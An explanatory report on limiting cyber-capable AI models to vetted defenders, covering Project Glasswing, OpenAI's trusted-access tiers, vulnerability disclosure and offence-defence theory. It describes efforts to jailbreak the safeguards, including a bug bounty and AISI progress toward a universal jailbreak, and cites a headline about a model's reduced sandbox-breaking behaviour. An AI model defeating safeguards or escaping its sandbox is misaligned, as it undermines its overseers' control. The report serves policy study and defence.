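# Limiting a dangerous AI model to vetted defenders: when security risk justifies it

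## What restricted release is and how it has been used since 2026

Restricted release means making an AI model available only to organisations or people its developer has approved. Since early 2026, developers have used it for models that are unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. The aim is to let the people who maintain important software repair it before attackers have a comparable tool.

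The leading case is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations in April 2026 and withheld it from everyone else. OpenAI has relied more on a standing trusted-access programme, in which users who prove their identity and purpose meet fewer refusals. People disagree about when a model's danger justifies keeping it from the public, and much of that disagreement stems from how software flaws are found and repaired.

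### From a flaw to a fix

Suppose two volunteers maintain Shrinkpic, a free program that turns photographs into thumbnails, and several thousand websites run it on pictures their visitors upload. Every picture file begins with the picture's width and height. Shrinkpic sets aside enough memory for a picture of that size, then copies in the picture data that follows without checking that it fits. If a file gives dimensions for ten pixels but contains ten thousand, the extra data overwrites whatever is stored next to it in memory. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that an attacker could use.

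Most such files would just crash the program, but with patience someone can arrange the surplus data so that the web server runs commands hidden in the picture. Such a picture is an *exploit*, which is working code or a set of steps that turns a vulnerability into an attack.

On 1 March, a security researcher reading Shrinkpic's code notices the missing check, a flaw that has been there for eleven years. The flaw is a *zero-day* because the volunteers don't know about it and so have had no days to fix it. She writes to them privately and attaches, as proof, a picture that makes the server print one harmless line of text. She tells them she will publish the details in ninety days, or earlier if a fix comes out before then. This way of reporting a flaw is called *coordinated disclosure*. The volunteers write a *patch*, a change to the code that adds the check. They test that her picture no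 longer works on the corrected program, and release a new version on 22 March.

From then on the vulnerability is an *N-day*, meaning it has been public for N days. Attackers can still exploit it on any website that has not installed the patch. The patch helps them a little, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which lines the volunteers changed. A site whose owner never reads the announcement may stay vulnerable for years.

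Real cases follow the same steps, but the engineering is harder. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI's researchers, working with a model named GPT-5.6-Cyber, found that V8 wrongly skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers. An attacker could use the error to read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. With this flaw alone, the attacker would remain inside a sealed-off region of memory, but the researchers had a second flaw that led out of it. Together, the two formed an exploit chain. The researchers reported their findings to Google through coordinated disclosure, and Google fixed the vulnerability, now catalogued as CVE-2026-15903.

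Those who find a security flaw sometimes want to claim the discovery before a fix exists. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised to publish a cryptographic hash for many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. A hash is a short fingerprint computed, in this case, from the full description of a flaw. It doesn't reveal the description, but it lets Anthropic prove later that it had the description when it published the hash.

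### Why one skill serves both sides

Before writing to the volunteers, the researcher did only what an attacker would also do. She read the code, found the flaw and built a file that exploits it. The exploit also had a defensive use, because the volunteers needed one to test their patch. A capability that can serve both defence and attack is called *dual use*.

A developer can't easily remove a model's security skills without weakening its other abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in security to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software, and customers pay for that ability in a coding model. The wording of a request also reveals little about the user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code," which might come from a maintainer preparing a patch or a thief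 who has copied somebody else's code.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how its models respond to two related requests. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit of an already public flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, but for a verified defender it writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asks to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 refuses this even for the verified defender, and only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. The exploit barely changes between the two requests, so the important question is whether the target's owner has given permission. A model cannot reliably tell that from the code, which explains the interest in verifying the user.

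### Four ways to release a model

A developer that has trained a dangerous AI model can keep it internal, give access to a few selected users, sell filtered access to the public, or release the weights publicly.

Under *no release*, only the developer's own staff use the model. This is usually temporary. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its model Astra internal when it delayed the launch after safety testing.

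Under *restricted release*, the developer gives only particular organisations, which this report calls partners, access to a model. Partners send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company instead of receiving the model itself, so the developer can monitor their use and cut off their access. For example, users of the Mythos models must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

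*General release with safeguards* opens the model to any paying or registered customer. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that block or limit dangerous uses. Many of the filters are classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests and answers for signs of dangerous uses such as exploit-writing. Classifiers sometimes miss these uses and sometimes block legitimate security work. A trusted-access programme supplements a general release by relaxing the safeguards for people who have passed a check.

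With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can download and run them. Because use doesn't pass through the developer's servers, the developer cannot monitor it. Nor can the developer withdraw the model, and a user with some skill can train it to stop refusing requests. With every other kind of release, the developer can still withdraw access later. In February 2026, OpenAI already expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be broadly available soon.

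Since version 5, Anthropic has released one underlying model in two of these ways at once. Only approved users get *Mythos*, the form with fewer safeguards, while *Fable* has strong safeguards and is for general release. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable's classifiers in version 5.2 block most biology research and high-risk security tasks such as exploit generation and penetration testing (a trial attack on a system with its owner's consent). When a customer asks for blocked security work, Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, answers instead. The two forms should otherwise behave alike, and Anthropic attributes differences in their reported scores to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. On one benchmark of scientific research, the scores are 74.6% and 75.3%.

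The public could not use Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model, in any form. OpenAI's restricted models that spring, by contrast, were variants of publicly available models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI wrote that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. "Restricted release" can therefore mean holding back a capability that nobody outside the developer has yet, or holding back a version of a public model that has the same capability but refuses less.

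### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known precedent is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that continued any passage a user gave it. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published only a small version and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and the training data. OpenAI said it feared that malicious users would generate misleading news articles, impersonate people, and automate spam and abuse.

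OpenAI then released the model in stages, publishing a medium-sized version in May 2019 and a larger one in August. Meanwhile, it shared the biggest versions with selected research partners, which was a small restricted release within the staged one. It released the full model on 5 November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI published open weights at each stage and never required members of the public to prove who they were, so anyone could get the full model after a nine-month wait.

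In *Claude Mythos*, a review of Anthropic's own safety documentation, the blogger thezvi says GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight, but that the worry was highly reasonable at the time because OpenAI did not know how text on demand would affect the world. He doesn't think the comparison with GPT-2 counts against Anthropic, because the fear in 2019 was general, while in 2026 Anthropic could point to security holes in specific operating systems and browsers. He acknowledges that he is taking Anthropic's word for this.

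### The releases of 2026

OpenAI acted first, announcing Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it described as its most cyber-capable so far. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. Research teams that wanted a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work.

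Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The launch partners were eleven outside organisations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that such capabilities would soon spread to less careful people. It said it did not plan to make this model generally available, but wanted to offer models of the same class to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125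 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could analyse compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships, without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the trusted-access programme would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, though the new model went at first to a limited number of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's "more restrictive rollout".

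GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI recommended that most security teams instead use GPT-5.5, released two weeks earlier, through the trusted-access programme. In May OpenAI also introduced Daybreak, the initiative that includes its later security offerings (The Hacker News, 2026).

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 organisations beyond what it now counted as roughly 50 initial partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners are in more than 15 countries, and their industries include power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

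On 9 June, Fable 5 became the first Mythos-class model available to the public, with safeguards in place, while Mythos 5 went to selected organisations under Glasswing. A US export-control order suspended access to both models on 12 June, and the government had partly reversed it by 27 June, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

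OpenAI then faced the same difficulty. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Critical is a grade above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Three days later OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it graded High. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported this release alongside the delay of Astra. GPT-5.6-Cyber went further than GPT-5.5-Cyber because OpenAI had trained it to perform better at some specialised tasks, such as finding zero-days, as well as to refuse less often.

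OpenAI began releasing Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in a later OpenAI test of remote attacks, Astra refused every task even under Daybreak's standard access for approved defenders.

Until 6 October, Anthropic ran Glasswing for Mythos and a separate Cyber Verification Program that gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that the company merged the two into one programme with three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1, the version then current. Glasswing members would move to the least restricted level, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The broadest level was no longer limited to very large companies. Anthropic expected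 many companies that do defensive security work to qualify for it and aimed to answer applications within a few days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

Two days later the company launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a long-term commitment to securing shared systems. One part brings models and on-site engineers to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Another offers open-source projects free, regular security scans, so maintainers get the findings from Anthropic's strongest models.

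OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model of the same name on 5 November, describing it as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI classed the model as Critical and opened it to select customers at Daybreak's more permissive level, with wider access to come.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview in April. Mythos 5.2 still required approval through a verification programme, but corporate customers outside that programme could use it through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes, as Help Net Security notes.

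By late November the approved users included firms far less prominent than the launch partners. Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced on 21 November that it had access to Mythos 5.2, and its chief executive wrote the next day that the model's security was "now delivered to our customers". The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose its level of access or what it had run so far. On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work. GovCloud was the first region where approved customers could use a Mythos model on material subject to US arms-export rules, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

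## The case for giving chosen defenders a head start

Anthropic made its argument for restricted release when it launched Project Glasswing, and Shrinkpic, the thumbnail program with the eleven-year-old flaw, illustrates it. Suppose a new AI model can find that flaw overnight. If everyone gets the model on the same Monday, a thief and the two volunteers may both know about the flaw by Tuesday. The thief can start breaking into websites immediately, but the volunteers still have to write and test a patch, and then several thousand site owners have to install it. If the volunteers get the model three months before the thief does, most of those sites could be patched by the time he starts looking.

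Those three months are the *head start*, the time between defenders' first access to a capability and attackers' access to a similar one.

### What has to be true

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out the technical side of the argument in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The argument depends on six premises.

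1. *The model gives attackers something serious that they don't already have.* Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let them run commands on someone else's machine, and woke up to a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues add that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use at the time, was already very good at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them, so a large part of the added danger lay in writing exploits. If attackers could already get that elsewhere, the restriction would hardly slow them down, and defenders outside the programme would lose a useful tool for nothing.

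2. *Similar models will soon exist elsewhere.* In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within six to twelve months. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington think tank, most assessments suggest that China either has such capabilities already or will have them in slightly less than a year. If China has them already, there is no head start left against China. If nobody else were close, the hurry would disappear, and Anthropic would have to defend withholding the model for years, which is a different policy.

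3. *Safeguards are not yet good enough for general release.* A developer whose filters reliably stopped attacks and let defensive work through could sell the model to everybody. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough. Once they exist, only people whose legitimate work the filters block still need special access.

4. *A few organisations maintain software on which very many people depend.* Anthropic described the partners' systems as a very large portion of the world's shared attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could get in. One fix to Chrome can protect people who have never heard of Glasswing. But if the flaws that matter most sit in thousands of obscure programs and badly configured hospital networks, a programme for fifty large organisations will miss them.

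5. *The partners can fix much of that software in time.* Anthropic's own announcement was cautious here. It said that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months. If repairs are slow, attackers will get a comparable model while most of the flaws are still there, and the partners will have spent the head start compiling a list.

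6. *The model stays with the partners.* Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview notes that the partners' terms restrict them to cybersecurity work. If someone steals an account or a partner's employee misuses one, an attacker has the model and most defenders do not. For those defenders, that is worse than a general release, under which they would at least have had the same tool.

Most of these premises can be partly true and still support the argument. A restriction that fails after four months still gives the partners a four-month head start, and a partner that fixes half of its serious flaws is safer than one that fixes none. The argument also doesn't need the restriction to last. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but is unlikely to be durable, and Anthropic would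 agree, since it was planning for rivals to catch up within a year. The argument depends most on the premise about repairs, because the restriction achieves only a delay if the partners don't fix their flaws.

### The fuzzer comparison

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can direct their resources more efficiently and use the models to remove flaws before new code ships. In the short run, they say, attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release the models carelessly, and the transition may be tumultuous whatever the companies do.

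The two periods differ because of old code. If the Shrinkpic volunteers use a model to check next year's version before they release it, no attacker sees the flaws they remove. But this year's version is already on several thousand servers, and an attacker needs only one of its flaws.

Carlini and colleagues cite *fuzzers* as evidence for the long run. A fuzzer is an automated tool that feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watches for crashes. If run on Shrinkpic, it would generate garbled picture files until one crashed the program. When security teams first used fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster, and Carlini and colleagues say that attackers did. But a modern fuzzer called AFL is now a basic defensive tool, and a project named OSS-Fuzz puts significant resources into testing important open-source software.

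This history is a weak defense of Glasswing because nobody restricted fuzzers. Attackers could download AFL as easily as anyone else, and defenders still benefited more. Taken alone, the precedent supports general release better than restricted release. Carlini and colleagues use it only for their long-run forecast, which is fair, but they give no figures for how much harm attackers did with fuzzers in the early years. Those figures would help to judge whether a transition needs managing.

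One decent reply is that a fuzzer only finds crashes. Somebody still has to work out whether an attacker could use the crash and, if so, build the exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag in security, cites a 2017 finding by Ablon and Bogart that this took about three weeks on average, and treats it as work for a small pool of skilled people. Mythos Preview can do this work too. In one of Anthropic's tests, it combined flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, into an exploit that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. This took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The scarcity of experts gave defenders some protection from the flaws fuzzers found, but they can't count on that protection with Mythos Preview.

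Fuzzing also missed many flaws. Mythos Preview found a sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Many old flaws therefore remain for the new tools to find, even in heavily tested software.

Both points make the transition look more dangerous than the one fuzzers caused. They also weaken the long-run forecast. The history of a tool that only finds flaws is limited evidence about one that also exploits them, so the forecast needs other support.

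### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

Some of that support comes from *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending, which scholars of war usually express as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, extending a wall from half a border to the whole border doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as effective, because invaders can no longer walk round it.

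They applied the idea to zero-days. Suppose a system contains $N$ vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in effort $A$ and the defender effort $D$, measured so that one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a vulnerability that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

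The first factor is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds. The second is the fraction that the defender has missed. A better search tool acts like extra effort for whoever has it. With 100 vulnerabilities, the formula gives these results for some illustrative cases:

| Situation | Defender finds | Attacker finds | Attacker's zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the new tool | 10 | 10 | 9 |
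| Both have had it for a short time | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Both have had it for a long time | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Only the defender has it | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| The attacker gets it after the defender's head start | 90 | 50 | 5 |

When both sides get the tool together, the attacker's haul rises from 9 to 25 before it falls. At first the two sides search at random and mostly find different things. Later the defender has found nearly everything, so little is left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*, and it closely matches Anthropic's forecast. The last two rows show why a head start is attractive. It lets the defender skip the middle period, when the attacker's haul is largest.

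Garfinkel and Dafoe were less confident about that middle period than Anthropic is. Their formula assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. But they note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same vulnerabilities, which would help the defender, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. If a rival's model tends to find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, a head start is more useful, because the partners will be removing flaws that attackers were about to discover.

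Their long-run result is also conditional. Defenders win decisively if their tools can find a large majority of the vulnerabilities in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones. The formula assumes a fixed number of vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether the tools will be fast enough.

The formula also treats a vulnerability as harmless once the defender has found it. Shrinkpic's flaw stayed dangerous for weeks after the researcher reported it, and on some websites for years. For a real system, $D$ should count only the vulnerabilities that defenders have fixed on the machines people use. If the partners have found 90 of the 100 but fixed only 20 by the time the attacker finds 50, the attacker has 40 usable vulnerabilities instead of 5.

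Garfinkel and Dafoe also discuss an older objection by the security researcher Eric Rescorla. He argued that finding and fixing flaws barely reduces the attacker's supply, because an attacker is unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw that a defender finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the same result when the defender has found only a small share of the flaws. By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is most of them if their software contains 15,000, but too few to make much difference to an attacker searching at random if it contains a million. Nobody knows the total, though the partners can get more protection from their work by starting with the flaws that are easiest to find or would do the most damage.

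### Structured access and differential access

The idea of keeping a model on the developer's servers and controlling who uses it also predates Glasswing. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the idea and developed a theory of it, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. Structured access lets people use an AI system's capabilities through controlled interactions, without giving them enough information to copy or alter the system. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

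He argues that a developer can't get the same control by publishing some information about a model and hiding the rest, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

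Structured access therefore needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. They can be technical, such as a filter, or procedural, such as vetting. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from removing the use controls or building their own version without them. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 doesn't meet this definition, because anyone who downloaded a copy could change it. The release of Mythos Preview qualifies because partners reached the model through cloud services, under terms that limited its use.

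Shevlane's theory supports the premise that a developer can restrict a model to chosen users. It is less useful for deciding how long to do so, because his aim of blocking harmful uses while leaving safe ones open doesn't require a deadline. But he also warns that use controls fail if other people can easily reproduce the system. Although Anthropic can stop its partners from copying Mythos, it can't stop another company from training an equivalent, so its control over the capability lasts only until somebody else releases one.

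*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) summarises an earlier analysis in which Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing something dangerous matters less if attackers would probably have obtained it anyway, and that it benefits defenders less when solutions are difficult to spread. Both points apply to Glasswing. Withholding a model achieves little against attackers who will soon have a similar one, and patches don't protect sites whose owners don't install them.

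Shevlane also addresses the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which may have a commercial interest in the decisions they make. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that giving everyone a copy wouldn't really distribute power over the technology, because each user could use it freely but would have no say in how others used it.

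In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, turned these ideas into a plan for cyber defence. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* defines *differential access* as shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches:

- *Promote Access*, for lower-risk capabilities, encourages wide adoption through open access.
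- *Manage Access*, for medium-risk ones, controls distribution and gives priority to certain defenders.
- *Deny by Default*, for the highest-risk ones, limits access to select defenders.

Differential access is different from locking a model away because even the strictest approach gives some defenders access. Glasswing in April was close to Deny by Default, while OpenAI's trusted-access programme looked more like Manage Access.

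Ee and Kraprayoon, who co-wrote the IAPS report, returned to the subject in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), when Glasswing had been running for two months. In 2025 they had proposed small, trusted coalitions in which AI developers would help organisations central to the software supply chain to test and patch their code. They had in mind members such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners. They were therefore sympathetic to the project, but they thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access to a model into protection for the organisations that most needed it.

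Ee and Kraprayoon compare the head start to a Covid-19 lockdown, which gives countries time to make and distribute vaccines. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker and too few of its elderly took them, so many people died when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon fear something similar if the head start ends and hospitals, water utilities and ports are no better defended. To use a powerful model, a hospital needs people who can supervise it and tools tested on hospital systems. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them.

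They would also have developers train models for tasks that favour defence, such as automated patching and tracking which machines an organisation owns. Attack and defence overlap heavily, but some tasks help only defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of rewriting a program in a memory-safe language, which prevents errors like Shrinkpic's but is of no use to an attacker.

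Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that a head start delays the benefits of a new model for everyone outside the programme, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes the developer's claims about the danger harder for outsiders to check.

### When the restriction was supposed to end

In April, Anthropic made general release of Mythos-class models conditional on safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It wanted the public to use such models for cybersecurity and other purposes, and it planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk. On 2 June, it added that the safeguards had to be strong and precise, and that it had not yet developed them.

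A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, saying its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to offering a public version.

Anthropic had evidence for the change. When testers did not try to get round the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on tests of offensive hacking. Outsiders in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a method that would reliably defeat the safeguards (a universal jailbreak) and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch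 them before anyone used them at scale.

The safeguards were strong but somewhat imprecise. Anthropic admitted that they sometimes blocked harmless requests, and flagged security requests went to Opus 4.8. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), fairly describes the result, since the capability that had led to the restriction stayed restricted.

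Fable therefore only partly met the April condition. On Anthropic's evidence, the company could block the most dangerous outputs well enough to sell the model. It could not yet let the public use a Mythos-class model for cybersecurity, which had been part of the goal.

None of these conditions concerned the head start itself. Anthropic did not promise to lift the restriction once partners had patched a certain share of their flaws, or once a rival released an equally capable model. The system card states that the decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, so that policy didn't provide a test for lifting the restriction either.

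## Three rival views: wider access, doubt about the danger, and public control

Anthropic chose which organisations got Mythos Preview and judged when its safeguards were good enough for a public version. OpenAI objected that such a short list left out too many defenders. Sceptics doubted that the model was unusual enough to need restricting. Other critics think a company should not make these decisions for everyone else, however dangerous its model is.

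### Wide access for verified defenders

The two volunteers who maintain Shrinkpic had no chance of becoming Glasswing partners, because Anthropic wanted organisations whose failure could harm many millions of people and Shrinkpic runs on a few thousand websites. The program's obscurity won't deter a thief who wants to break into those websites, and making Chrome safer won't protect them.

OpenAI made the general version of this argument in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* in April 2026. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote in the foreword that limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners "misses the central challenge", because attackers will not wait. Middling models already help criminals write phishing messages, scout targets and develop malware, so defenders outside a restricted release face AI-assisted attacks now, with weaker tools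 than they could have.

Anthropic and OpenAI both expected the strongest capabilities to spread soon. Anthropic saw this as a reason to give the most important defenders a head start, while OpenAI saw it as a reason to equip as many defenders as possible before they spread.

OpenAI had another reason to dislike a policy built around one dangerous model. People were getting steadily better hacking results from existing models by improving the software around them and giving them more computing time. If danger grows that way, a developer that waits for an obviously dangerous model will start too late. OpenAI therefore wanted safeguards and access to expand together, on three principles:

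- *Democratised access* means making defensive tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. OpenAI wanted to decide who qualifies by clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate those decisions over time.
- *Iterative deployment* means releasing models carefully, learning from how people use and abuse them, and adjusting the safeguards.
- *Ecosystem resilience* means supporting defenders with grants, help for open-source projects and tools such as Codex Security, which scans code and proposes fixes. By mid-April OpenAI credited it with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws.

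Glasswing conflicts mainly with democratised access. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". No company can assess by hand every hospital, water utility and software project with a good reason to want the model. There is also a moral problem, because whoever draws up the list of approved users decides whose systems stay exposed. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told Axios and other outlets that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

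OpenAI's alternative was to make the checks stricter as the capability became more dangerous. Someone tidying up their own code would need little vetting, while someone who wanted a model that writes exploits would have to accept monitoring and security commitments. The entry check in April was modest. Willison (2026) noted in *14th April 2026*, an entry on his software blog, that users could verify themselves with a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed.

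Small defenders are central to the case for wider access, but OpenAI concedes in its own plan that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't operate a frontier cyber model. It intended to reach them through intermediaries such as security vendors, industry bodies and government-supported programmes. Among companies, it would give priority to those whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, which is close to Anthropic's reason for choosing the Glasswing partners. A hospital with no security staff would therefore get its protection from a large supplier under either plan.

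The argument is much stronger for people who can use the model but are not important enough to make a short list, such as the Shrinkpic volunteers and the researcher who found their flaw. They might get the tool only if access required an identity check instead of an invitation.

### How the two companies' programmes converged

OpenAI became more restrictive as its models improved. When it introduced the GPT-5.6 family on 26 June, it repeated that it believed in broad access. But at the US government's request, it first gave access to a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

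In August OpenAI divided its trusted-access programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with looser filters, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for developing exploits and testing live systems. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%. Wide access through Blue therefore supported a lot of defensive work but almost none of the offensive techniques that defenders sometimes need.

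Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September the company said it would release the model broadly but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the group as a handful of partners. OpenAI said access through Daybreak Blue would follow. But the current rules in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* keep the standard safeguards on Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue users and reduce refusals only under Red.

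Access to GPT-6 Cyber is narrower still. A company fills in a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI decides whether the company is eligible and suitable for Red. The company then needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. An administrator has to switch on access, which is off by default, and programs must normally call the model from approved network addresses. The company may use this access only for its internal security work. Security vendors that want to build OpenAI's models into their products go through a separate partner programme.

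International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco as early users. The last two were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI planned to extend the model to all approved Red customers within weeks and is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money.

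Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users prompt the model directly, because a malicious user can steer it. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less to misuse. Anthropic therefore began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security and working with security companies to put it in their products. This lets a small organisation benefit from the model without passing a check designed for people who write exploits.

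In October Anthropic also opened direct access to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the present terms:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | None for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised trial attacks, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
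| Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | 25 | None, since Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

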